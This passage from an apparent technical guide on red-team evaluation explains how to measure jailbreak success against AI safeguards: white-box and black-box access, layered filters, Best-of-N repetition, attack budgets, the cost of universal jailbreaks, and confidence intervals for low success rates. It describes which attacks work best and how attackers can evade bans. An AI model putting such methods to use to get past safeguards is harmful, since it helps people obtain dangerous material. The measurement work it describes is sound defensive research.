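
Even a white-box attack aimed at a particular safeguard can succeed far less often than the best possible attack would. JBShield is a defence that checks a model's internal activations for signs of both toxic content and a jailbreak. Its designers reported an attack success rate of 0% on Llama 3 8B against versions of GCG modified to evade it. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) used the same kind of access but gave the search a different objective, and its attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations and 53.4% in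 the strongest. Derya and Sunar then built their own defence, against which their best white-box attack succeeded only 7% of the time and required 13 times as much computation. That is encouraging, but someone else may find a better attack on their defence, as they did on JBShield.

### What white-box testing adds anyway

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that white-box tests are more useful even for a system that customers can only use as a black box. It concedes that some black-box methods, including attacks written by people, compete well with white-box methods on language models, but argues that the two kinds of method find different attacks. People tend to write jailbreaks in ordinary language, whereas gradient-based searches find strings of gibberish that nobody would think of typing.

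An attacker may benefit from gradient-based searches even without access to a hosted model's weights. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were strings that researchers had computed on open-weight models and then transferred. A tester who uses only handwritten prompts would miss these attacks.

Latent space attacks, in which the tester alters the model's activations directly, are harder to interpret. If the model still gives no harmful answer, that is stronger evidence of safety than if a prompt had failed to get one. If it does give one, the model has the dangerous knowledge, but a customer of a hosted service might not be able to get at it, because there may be no prompt that produces the same activations.

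Because any method gives only a lower bound on α\*, it makes sense to run several and report the highest rate any of them reaches, along with the access that method needed. Averaging the rates of a strong attack and several weak ones would make the system look safer just because the testers had tried more attacks that didn't work.

### One layer or the whole system

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box tests because their results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. This is an advantage only if the tester attacks the system that customers will get, since a tester can also run a black-box test on a bare model that no customer will use.

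The main jailbreak evaluation in the GPT-5.6 system card is a test of this kind. OpenAI took difficult attacks from its internal red teaming and ran them on the models without the full set of production safeguards. The attacks adapt and escalate over several turns of conversation. A grader scored the responses by whether they would meaningfully help someone do harm. OpenAI reports the result as a worst-case defender success rate, so a higher figure is better, and says that GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5.

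OpenAI calls these results "directional rather than definitive" and says it is still changing the evaluation and expects the comparison between models to change too. It also warns that the results vary more when the attacker has a large budget, because both the model and the grader have to be robust in every scenario. With a worst-case score, a single grading error can look like a model failure.

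The figure is useful for tracking one layer. It suggests that the model's own resistance to these attacks did not change much between GPT-5.5 and Sol, and it gives some idea of what would protect the public if an attacker got past the classifiers. It does not estimate how often attacks succeed on the deployed product. If the outer layers only block answers, that rate is

Pr(success) = Pr(the model complies) × Pr(the filters miss it, given that the model complies).

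The bare-model test measures only the first factor. A separate test of the filters may not give the second, which is the share of this attack's harmful answers that the filters miss. An attack that makes the model write in a disguised form may also hide the answer from the filters. Suppose an attack gets a harmful answer from the bare model 20% of the time. OpenAI's two-stage monitor missed 5.2% of the high-risk biology material in its test set, and multiplying the two rates gives about 1%. But if the monitor missed half of the harmful answers this attack produced, the true figure would be 10%.

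The best way to avoid this guess is to run the same attack with the filters off and then on. In OpenAI's CyberGym test, the filters cut the jailbreak's success rate from 83.0% to 10.0%, or by about seven eighths, before the final repairs.

Adding a filter that only blocks cannot raise an attack's success rate, so the rate measured on the model without the filter is an upper bound for the same attack on the filtered system. This bound does not cover other attacks or defences that do more than block. Hong and colleagues found cases in which adding a defence turned a previously safe output into a harmful one.

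The finished product can also have weaknesses that no test of the model would find. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI, CAISI found two conventional security flaws and at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and this worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

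In the same period, the AI Security Institute found configurations of OpenAI's products in which harmful material could get in or out without triggering moderation. A filter may get excellent results on a test set and still miss harmful messages because they never reach it.

Testing only the whole system has a drawback too. If every attack fails, the tester can't tell whether several layers could each have stopped the attacks or only one could. A developer who later loosens one layer, perhaps because it annoys legitimate users, may not know how much protection is left. Some customers also don't get every layer. Anthropic lets some users reach models whose output its real-time classifiers don't restrict, so test results that include those restrictions don't apply to those users.

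### Does extra access exaggerate the danger?

Developers who have given testers extra access say it speeds up the work. Anthropic reports that documents about its safeguards helped government testers target promising areas "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses", and that live classifier scores let them refine their attacks. OpenAI reports that the AI Security Institute's testers, who could read the safety monitor's reasoning, produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

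Speed matters because testers usually have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators got about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Attackers far outnumber testers and have no such deadline. Extra access can partly make up for this by letting a few testers find in days what many outsiders might find in months.

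On the other hand, testers with extra access may find attacks that outsiders would never have found. OpenAI says that the AI Security Institute's extra access exposed some failures that would have been much harder for malicious users to reach. It also reports the institute's view that, by the end of the work, developing a universal jailbreak against the full system set off many moderation flags. If bans had been switched on, an attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing.

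This is a reasonable objection to treating the testers' success rate as the public's. But a jailbreak is usually text, so extra access mainly makes it easier to find, and people without that access can often use it once it's found. Banning attackers while they develop a jailbreak also gives little protection if they develop it elsewhere or copy someone else's. Bans may do more against an attack that needs hundreds of turns, since the model's developer has many chances to notice it in use.

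After finding an attack with extra access, a tester can repeat it from an ordinary account with every safeguard switched on, including account bans. If the attack still works, the developer still doesn't know how soon an outsider would find it. If it fails, the developer has learned that one layer has a weakness that another layer currently covers. In that case a report needs both results, because the first alone would overstate the immediate danger and the second alone would hide how much depends on the layer that blocked the attack.

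Giving testers more access also creates security risks. A leaked list of working attacks, or of the thresholds at which the filters act, would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Charnock and colleagues think developers can mostly manage these risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, and interfaces that let testers run white-box methods without copying the weights. They suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for significant jumps in capability, and white-box access for very large jumps or when the release decision depends on the results. Few tests in this field are white-box, though many should be by that last standard.

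The table below applies these points to the hosted forms of release. Testers should have at least the access that attackers will have, and they should test the version attackers will reach. Any access beyond that helps testers find weaknesses faster.

| Form of release | What an attacker may have | Layers to test | Access for testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | A staff login, perhaps to a version without production filters; for some staff, the weights | The model with only its internal safeguards; staff access controls and monitoring | Black-box for ordinary staff; white-box for staff who can reach the weights |
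| Trusted partners | An approved account with looser restrictions, or a stolen one | The exact configuration that partners get, with its identity checks and monitoring; the bare model if partners bypass the filters | Black-box from a partner account, then grey-box with filter scores |
| Public app | An ordinary account that the developer can ban, plus any files, browsing or tools in the app | The whole product, including its tools and bans; then each layer alone | Grey-box with bans off to find attacks; black-box with bans on to repeat them |
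| Public API | Automated queries, and token probabilities if the API returns them | The safeguards on the API itself, without any that customers might add | As for the app, plus every signal that the API returns |
| API that allows retraining | The ability to train the hosted model on the attacker's own data | Checks on the training data; the retrained model; the filters around it | Grey-box with retraining, then black-box on the retrained model with all filters on |

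## How does the result change with the attacker's attempts and money?

The bank's testers tried each off-topic request five times. A bored customer might give up after two tries, while someone with a short program could send ten thousand messages overnight. Both have the same black-box access, so the bank also has to know the attack budget to estimate how often an attacker will get a poem.

### From one try to many

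Suppose that each try at a request succeeds with probability p and that the tries are independent, so the outcome of one doesn't change the chances of the next. A single try fails with probability 1 − p, and all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

Pr(success within k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, this gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and the 98% chance in 392 attempts mentioned earlier. A safeguard that stops 99 in 100 attempts at a given request therefore gives little protection against someone willing to try a few hundred times.

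Testers usually report an average over many requests, though, and the average isn't enough for this calculation. Suppose 1% of requests succeed every time and the rest never do. The average success rate per attempt is still 1%, but 100 tries at each request, or even a million, break only 1% of the requests. If instead half the requests succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do, the average is again 1%, but 100 tries at each request break 43% of them.

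The share of requests broken within k tries is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, where pᵢ is the success probability for request i. For a given average success probability p, this share is largest when all requests are equally vulnerable. 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ is therefore a ceiling, and the true share can be anywhere from p to that ceiling. To narrow the range, a tester has to repeat the same requests, because trying a thousand different requests once each gives a good estimate of p but no information about how much pᵢ varies between requests.

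Real attempts aren't always independent either. An attacker who learns from failures will succeed more often than the formula predicts, and one who risks losing an account will succeed less often. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failure has a 5% chance of leading to a ban. An attacker who continues until succeeding or being banned has about a 17% chance of success. With ten accounts the chance rises to about 84%, so in this example the number of accounts limits the attacker more than the number of messages.

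### What persistence achieved

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested how much repeated attempts help an attacker. Their program sends a harmful request repeatedly, making small random changes to the text each time, until the model gives a harmful answer or the program has made N attempts. They ran it on 159 requests with up to 10,000 attempts each, and checked by hand every answer that an automated judge flagged.

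Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when each was asked once, unaltered. With the random changes, it complied with 41% within 100 tries per request and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o complied with 50% within 100 tries, at a total cost of $9, and 89% within 10,000. With 500 tries per request, the random changes got GPT-4o to comply with 56% of requests, 22 times as many as repeating the unaltered requests did. Both models are now old, so these percentages don't describe current ones, but they show that a model with a low rate on the first try can have a much higher rate after many tries.

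Requests also differed in how hard they were to break. If all had been equally vulnerable, a 41% success rate after 100 tries would imply that each try succeeded about 0.5% of the time, and 1,000 tries would have broken 99.5% of the requests. But 10,000 tries left 22% unbroken.

When Hughes and colleagues resent their successful prompts, they got a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. This low rate doesn't undo the harm, since the attacker already has the answer, but it makes repairs harder to test. If a developer changes a safeguard and reruns the prompt once, the prompt will fail about 80% of the time even if the change did nothing. The developer would need to see about 14 failures in a row before the chance of getting that result with an ineffective change fell below 5%.

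### Predicting a large budget from a small one

Ten thousand tries per request is expensive for a tester, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the result from fewer. Hughes and colleagues found that their success rates roughly followed a power law,

−log(success rate) = a × N⁻ᵇ,

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. They fitted the curve to the first 1,000 tries and extended it to the full budget, up to 10,000. The predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average across text, image and audio attacks. For the models that turned out to be most vulnerable, the predictions were consistently too low.

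Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, start from the differences between requests. They assume that the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. After n tries at each request, they choose the curve that best fits the numbers of successes. For large N, the share of requests still unbroken then shrinks according to

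unbroken share at N tries = unbroken share at n tries × (n / N)ᵞ.

The exponent γ depends on how many requests have almost no chance of succeeding on a given try. When many requests are this hard, γ is small and extra tries break few more. Suppose 100 tries break 60% of requests and γ is 0.3. Each tenfold increase in tries then halves the unbroken share, so 1,000 tries would break about 80% and 10,000 about 90%.

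Feng and colleagues tested this on twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. Using 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the formula for independent tries, had an average error of 12.04 points and was too low in eleven of the twelve cases. It underestimates because it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 tries will never succeed, but a request that succeeds on average once in 1,000 tries has about a 90% chance of no successes in 100.

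The choice of curve is open to dispute. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied the same method to a combination of attacks and found that no single Beta curve fitted. Some requests broke on nearly every try, others broke rarely, and a large share never broke in 100 tries. It therefore adds a group of requests whose probability of breaking is exactly zero. This matters a great deal for long forecasts, because a Beta curve implies that every request eventually breaks, whereas the amended curve levels off below 100%. But 100 tries are too few to distinguish a request that never breaks from one that breaks once in 10,000 tries.

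*Escaping Alignment* (2026) also disputes the power law, and attributes a reported acceleration at large N to small datasets. With 159 requests, only eight determine the curve above 95%. Nguyen and colleagues also do not settle how many of the extra successes from repeated sampling are real rather than incoherent answers that the judge misclassifies.

A forecast for ten times as many tries therefore has decent support, at least for the weakly defended models that Feng and colleagues tested, where 1,000 tries succeeded on at least 72% of the requests. On a well-defended model, the tester may see only a few successes, and the fitted exponent would depend heavily on them.

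### Forecasting the worst of many requests

Attackers can reword a request instead of repeating it. With thousands of people trying thousands of wordings, one may work far better than any the testers tried. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a wording's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the harmful output. The paper uses a sample of m wordings to forecast the highest elicitation probability among a much larger set of n wordings. The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the worst flood in a century.

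1. Draw m wordings at random from the same source that the attackers will use, and measure the elicitation probability p of each. The tester can sample many answers, or compute the probability of a particular harmful answer directly from the token probabilities.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share S of the wordings that score at least as high.
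4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, through these ten points. Extreme value theory predicts a line for a broad class of distributions.
5. Extend the line to the share 1/n, which gives the score that about one wording in n will exceed.
6. Convert that score back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose the most effective of 100 wordings works once in a million (10^6) tries and the most effective of 1,000 works once in 10,000 (10^4). If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in the number of wordings, from 6 to 4, then to 2.67 and 1.78. The most effective of 100,000 wordings would then work about once in 60 tries, although the tester never saw one that worked more often than once in 10,000.

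To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model without refusal training write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. Their method, which fits only the top ten scores, had an average error of 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. Assuming that all the scores follow a bell curve gave an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250, and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst among 90,000, their method came within a factor of ten in 86% of cases.

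Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a word that indicated the harmful information. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 17 percentage points on average, and they correctly predicted whether it would exceed 50% in three quarters of cases.

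Their results also show that a model can be unsafe even if no single wording works well. If request i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the chance that at least one of n requests succeeds, with one try each, is 1 minus the product of the (1 − pᵢ) terms. For example, trying 100,000 wordings once each gives a 63% chance of at least one success if each wording works once in 100,000 tries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the worst request. If a share F of requests have a risk below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new requests has a risk at or above it is 1 − Fⁿ.

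Even with an error as large as a factor of 50, the forecast may still be useful when the alternative is to report that nothing happened in 1,000 tries. Its greater weakness is the assumption in the first step that attackers draw their wordings from the same source as the tester. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt to the model, but they did not test this. The forecast covers more attacks of the same kind, and a new kind could succeed far more often.

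### Comparing attacks on equal budgets

Which attack is strongest depends on the tester's budget. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 black-box attacks on five models. It counted every response from the target model, including refusals, as one call and allowed each attack at most 100 calls per request. Three of the attacks use a short list of fixed templates and run out after five to eight calls, while the other eight can continue. For five of those eight, the table gives the share of 100 requests on which the attack succeeded, averaged over the five models.

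| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

All of these except Best-of-N use a second language model to write or refine the attacks. ReNeLLM is the strongest at every budget, but the ranking of the others changes. TAP is well ahead of Best-of-N at one call, level with it at 30 and behind it at 100. PAIR rises from last of the eight at one call to third at five, then falls to sixth. More elaborate attacks weren't always better. CodeAttack, which uses eight fixed templates and no second model, succeeded on 91.2% of the requests, more than any other attack in the table except ReNeLLM.

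He et al. count calls to the target because every black-box attack needs them and because repeated suspicious calls can get an attacker limited or banned. But an attacker can make fewer of these calls by relying more on another model. To break 60% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM needed one call to the target and an average of 17 to its own rewriting model. PAIR needed 13 calls to the target but only seven to its helper model. An attacker worried about bans would choose ReNeLLM, since the target's developer never sees the calls to the rewriting model.

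The team then built its own attack from the cheapest effective parts of the others and tried it on newer hosted models, with 20 calls per request and a different judge. It succeeded on 85% of requests on GPT-5, 80% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 46% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the same budget, Best-of-N succeeded on 7%, 2% and 12%, respectively. A developer who tested GPT-5 only with Best-of-N at this budget would have greatly underestimated its vulnerability.

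The uncertainty intervals behind these rankings reflect only the choice of requests, not variation between reruns of the attacks or errors by the judge, and the intervals for some attacks overlap. The comparison also leaves out multi-turn attacks, the price of the calls, and the work of writing templates. Still, the order of the attacks changes with the budget, which is a good reason to report the whole curve of success against budget. A decision-maker can then read off the success rate at the attacker budget specified in the threat model.

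### The price of a universal jailbreak

Another way to report robustness is to fix the result and measure what it costs. FAR.AI's leaderboard does this for universal jailbreaks.

*AI Security Leaderboard* collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request by themselves, and the rest strengthen, disguise or follow up an attack. They can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. The team tested 1,000 combinations chosen at random and 500 chosen by one experienced red-teamer, who favoured techniques that tend to work but didn't tailor them to any one model.

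The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Each domain had 72 requests. To save money, the team first tried every combination on eight requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least half. It tried these on 24 new requests, again kept those that worked on at least half, and then tested the remaining combinations on all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

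| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks far more often than the random ones, at 77% versus 6% on Grok 4.5 and 46% versus 2% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both sets did best in the same domains, so the expert seems to have exploited known weaknesses more efficiently rather than found new ones.

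The 75% bar is stricter than it looks because FAR.AI's automated judges undercount successes. They missed 23.6% of the successes that people recognised and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. At those rates, a combination would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology the judges missed a third of the successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would average about 67%. These error rates come from a mixed sample of responses and may be lower for the clearest successes. The bar isn't impossible to clear, since the expert's combinations yielded ten universal jailbreaks in biology on the older Grok 4.3.

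The random search found no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 worked "across every domain we tested", but the technical report doesn't support this for biology. The safeguards may really be stronger in biology, since Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked most plain biology requests before the model answered. A decision about biological misuse should therefore not rely on the overall ranking.

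### How the cost formula works

The $58 and $278 are simple averages, the money spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, and 63 jailbreaks may be minor variations on a few ideas. An appendix to *AI Security Leaderboard* therefore estimates what an attacker would spend before finding the first:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × duplication factor.

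The imagined attacker draws combinations at random, tries each on eight requests, and drops those that work on fewer than half. The attacker then tests the rest on up to 103 requests each, including the first eight. With 103 requests, the attacker can tell a jailbreak that works 75% of the time from one that works 85% of the time, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the weaker one and an 80% chance of correctly accepting the stronger one. If a share s of the combinations pass the first test, the average number of attempts per combination is 8 + s × (103 − 8).

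The number of combinations tried is 1 divided by the chance that a random combination passes both tests. The duplication factor is 1 if the successful combinations are all different and rises as they share more techniques. It corrects for near-copies, which make a weakness look easier to find than it is.

Suppose an attempt costs $0.02, a tenth of the combinations survive the screen, one in 50 passes both tests, and the duplication factor is 2. The attacker makes 17.5 attempts per combination on average and pays 0.02 × 17.5 × 50 × 2, or $35. Without the screen, the attacker would make 103 attempts per combination and pay $206.

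With this formula, the cost on Grok 4.5 runs from $102 for chemical weapons to $206 for cyberattacks, and on Gemini 3.1 Pro from $307 to $581, leaving out biology. By the simple average, the cost for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5 is only $24. Changing the number of requests in the first screen, or dropping the screen, gives typical costs for Gemini from $285 to $3,300. The order of the models stays the same throughout, so the ranking is much more reliable than the dollar amounts.

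Where the search found no successes, the formula would divide by zero, so FAR.AI uses the highest success rate reasonably compatible with no successes, about three in 1,000 combinations (the next section explains this rule). This gives the bound of $14,200. The bound is the same for all twelve model-domain pairs without a success, including Grok 4.5 in biology, so it can't show which of them is best defended.

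The formula for the bound gives an average cost, although FAR.AI describes the bound as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence. When each draw has the same small chance of success, about 63% of attackers succeed before spending the average amount. If a thousand people search separately and the first to succeed posts the jailbreak online, everyone else can use it at almost no cost.

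The formula also covers only static attacks, which are fixed in advance. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which use the target's responses or internals to search for one that works, because running them across so many combinations and requests would have cost too much. *AI Security Leaderboard* acknowledges that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. A determined attacker who fails with standard techniques will probably start adapting them, so the $14,200 bound is least informative for the models that received it.

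The dollar figures exclude the cost of building the toolkit, the attacker's time and any accounts lost to bans. FAR.AI presents them as a measure of how hard an attack is to find, not as a market price. The figures are good evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lacked protection that their competitors had, but weaker evidence of how well protected those competitors are.

### Hours of expert work

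For a skilled attacker, time may be scarcer than money. The AI Security Institute's testers often needed only hours to jailbreak GPT-5.6 Sol. Even at $500 an hour, ten hours of an expert's time would cost $5,000, about a third of FAR.AI's lower bound for the same model. The testers had privileged access, so this isn't what an outsider would pay, but it shows how far a bound based on random search can exceed the cost of an expert attack.

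Hours are an intuitive measure and include the skill and adaptation that FAR.AI's formula leaves out, but they are hard to compare. An hour with live classifier labels and no risk of a ban helps an attacker much more than an hour without these advantages. Ten people working for one hour may report one hour or ten. A team that attacked the previous version of a model starts with ideas that may still work, so its hours can fall even if the safeguards have improved. The hours also depend on how many requests a jailbreak must work on to count as universal, and on whether the team stops counting at the first promising result or after confirming it.

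A single search is also a very noisy measurement. Suppose a team finds a universal jailbreak after six hours, as happened with GPT-5.5, and was equally likely to succeed in each hour of searching. The 95% confidence interval for the average search time then runs from about 1.6 to about 240 hours. If a search on the next model takes twelve hours, that is little evidence that its safeguards are twice as strong.

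The comparison should also include unsuccessful searches. If one team succeeds after six hours and two others give up after forty, reporting only the six hours makes the safeguards look weaker than they are. To measure progress between two versions, an evaluator could have several similar teams attack both, with the same access and the same definition of success. Each team would be randomly assigned which version to attack first. This would cost far more than a single search, but otherwise the evaluator can't distinguish a change in the safeguards from a change in the testers.

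## How should evaluators report uncertainty?

The bank's testers got seven poems in a hundred attempts, or 7%. If they repeated the test next week, they might get four or eleven. Some of the difference would be luck, because the chatbot picks its words partly at random. But the testers might also have chosen different requests or learned a new trick, and the bank might have updated the chatbot. A reader who sees only "7%, plus or minus 5 points" can't tell which of these causes the testers allowed for.

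### What a confidence interval covers

Researchers usually express uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range calculated from the data. If a test were repeated many times and a 95% interval calculated each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. In the usual formulas, each repetition uses new requests from the same source and new model outputs, but the same judge, testers, attacks and system.

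| Source of uncertainty | Example at the bank | Does an ordinary interval cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of requests | The testers might have picked twenty other off-topic requests | Yes, if they drew the requests at random and the formula allows for repeated tries |
| Randomness of outputs | The chatbot refuses a message once and answers it the next time | Yes, on the same conditions |
| The judge | The judge accepts a limerick about mortgages as banking advice | No, unless the calculation includes the judge's measured error rates |
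| Skill of the testers | A more inventive colleague was on holiday | No, unless several teams took part and the calculation allows for differences between them |
| Attack coverage | Nobody tried voice messages | No |
| Change after the test | The bank switches to a new model a month later | No |

A large automated test can look far more precise than it is, because more attempts reduce only the uncertainty from sampling requests and outputs. If 700 of 10,000 independent attempts produced a poem, the interval would shrink to between 6.5% and 7.5%, but the bank would know no more about its judge, its testers or the attacks they never tried.

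A confidence interval over test requests depends on how the testers chose them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. This is a reasonable approximation for exam questions, but attackers keep the requests that work instead of drawing them at random. An interval from a list of harmful requests therefore applies to other requests like those on the list, which may differ from what attackers will send.

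Under a conference checklist printed in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), researchers should state which factors of variability their error bars capture. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs the same information.

### Intervals for small counts

The simplest interval treats every attempt as an independent draw with the same chance of success. If a share p̂ of n attempts succeeded, the standard error, which measures how far p̂ typically falls from the true rate, is about √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). The 95% interval is

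p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The figure 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which the average of many independent draws approximately follows. For the bank's seven successes in a hundred, the interval runs from 2.0% to 12.0%.

The formula fails when successes are rare. With no successes in 50 attempts, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, even though 50 failures don't prove that no attack can work. With one success in 50, the interval starts below zero.

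Two older methods avoid both problems. The Wilson interval, from 1927, contains every true rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is calculated from p instead of p̂. Solving for p gives

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, uses the binomial probabilities directly. After s successes, its upper limit is the true rate at which s or fewer successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which s or more would occur that often.

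| Successes | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 1 of 50 | −1.9% to 5.9% | 0.4% to 10.5% | 0.05% to 10.6% |
| 7 of 100 | 2.0% to 12.0% | 3.4% to 13.7% | 2.9% to 13.9% |
| 0 of 300 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.3% | 0% to 1.2% |
| 1 of 10,000 | −0.010% to 0.030% | 0.002% to 0.057% | 0.0003% to 0.056% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared the normal interval with several alternatives in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation.) They simulated tests with known success rates, spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained it 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one came close to 95% even with far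 fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which researchers get by repeatedly resampling their own results, did poorly, as the normal interval did.

The normal interval's 92.5% coverage is an average over all success rates, but release tests mostly deal with rates near zero, where coverage can be much lower. If attacks succeed 1% of the time, 37% of tests with 100 attempts will record no successes. In those tests the interval has zero width and misses the true rate, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

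Miller recommends the normal formula and suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000 questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the formula works with thousands of questions, but they see no clear point at which a sample becomes large enough. They also argue that the alternatives are just as easy to compute and no worse on large samples. For attack success rates, their case is stronger than their title suggests, because the formula's accuracy depends on the number of successes as well as the number of attempts. With one success in 10,000 attempts, the normal interval still starts below zero, and its upper limit is only about half that of the exact interval.

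Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval to the exact one, which tends to be wider than necessary. But the exact interval guarantees at least 95% coverage if the attempts are independent, and that guarantee is probably worth some extra width when the claim is about safety.

### When no attack succeeds

Suppose n independent attempts all fail. If each had probability p of succeeding, the chance of this result was (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which that chance is 5%:

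(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. If 300 attempts all fail, the upper limit on the success rate is about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, 300 attempts would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. FAR.AI applied the same rule to its 1,000 random combinations of techniques.

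The table gives 1.2% for 0 of 300 because its intervals are two-sided and allow a 2.5% chance of error in each direction. When no attempt succeeds, the lower limit is already zero, so a one-sided limit makes more sense. Evaluators should state which kind of limit they use.

Setting an upper limit on the attack success rate that is ten times lower takes about ten times as many attempts. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 attempt in 10,000 succeeds, testers need log(0.05) / log(0.9999), or about 30,000 independent attempts without a success. One success among them would raise the limit to about 1.6 in 10,000. A team that can make only 300 attempts can't support a claim of 1 in 10,000, however good the safeguards are.

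If 300 attacks in a row fail, the upper 95% confidence limit on the attack success rate is about 1%. Whether that is low enough depends on how many attempts an attacker can make, since a persistent attacker could still break such a system within a few hours. The limit also assumes that the judge recognises every successful attack. If the judge catches only 80% of them, the limit rises from 1% to 1.25%.

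### Many tries at few requests

Testers often sample several outputs for each request. The results for one request tend to be similar, because attacks succeed much more often on some requests than on others. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, repeated each of 384 attacks 50 times and found that many had success rates near zero while a group of others worked much more often. Repeated tries at one request therefore give less information about the overall success rate than the same number of tries at different requests.

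Let m be the number of tries per request and ρ the correlation between two tries at the same request. If ρ is 0, the tries are independent. If ρ is 1, every try at a request has the same outcome, so one try would have been enough. The variance of the average success rate is larger than it would be for independent tries by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

which statisticians call the design effect. Dividing the total number of tries by this factor gives the effective number of independent tries.

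Suppose testers sample 100 prompts 10 times each, and the correlation between tries of the same prompt is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, so the 1,000 tries are worth about 182 independent ones. The interval should be about 2.3 times as wide as the one from the simple formula. If the testers sampled each prompt 100 times instead, their 10,000 tries would be worth only about 198 independent ones, and no amount of resampling would raise that number above 200. They would learn much more from 1,000 different prompts tried once each.

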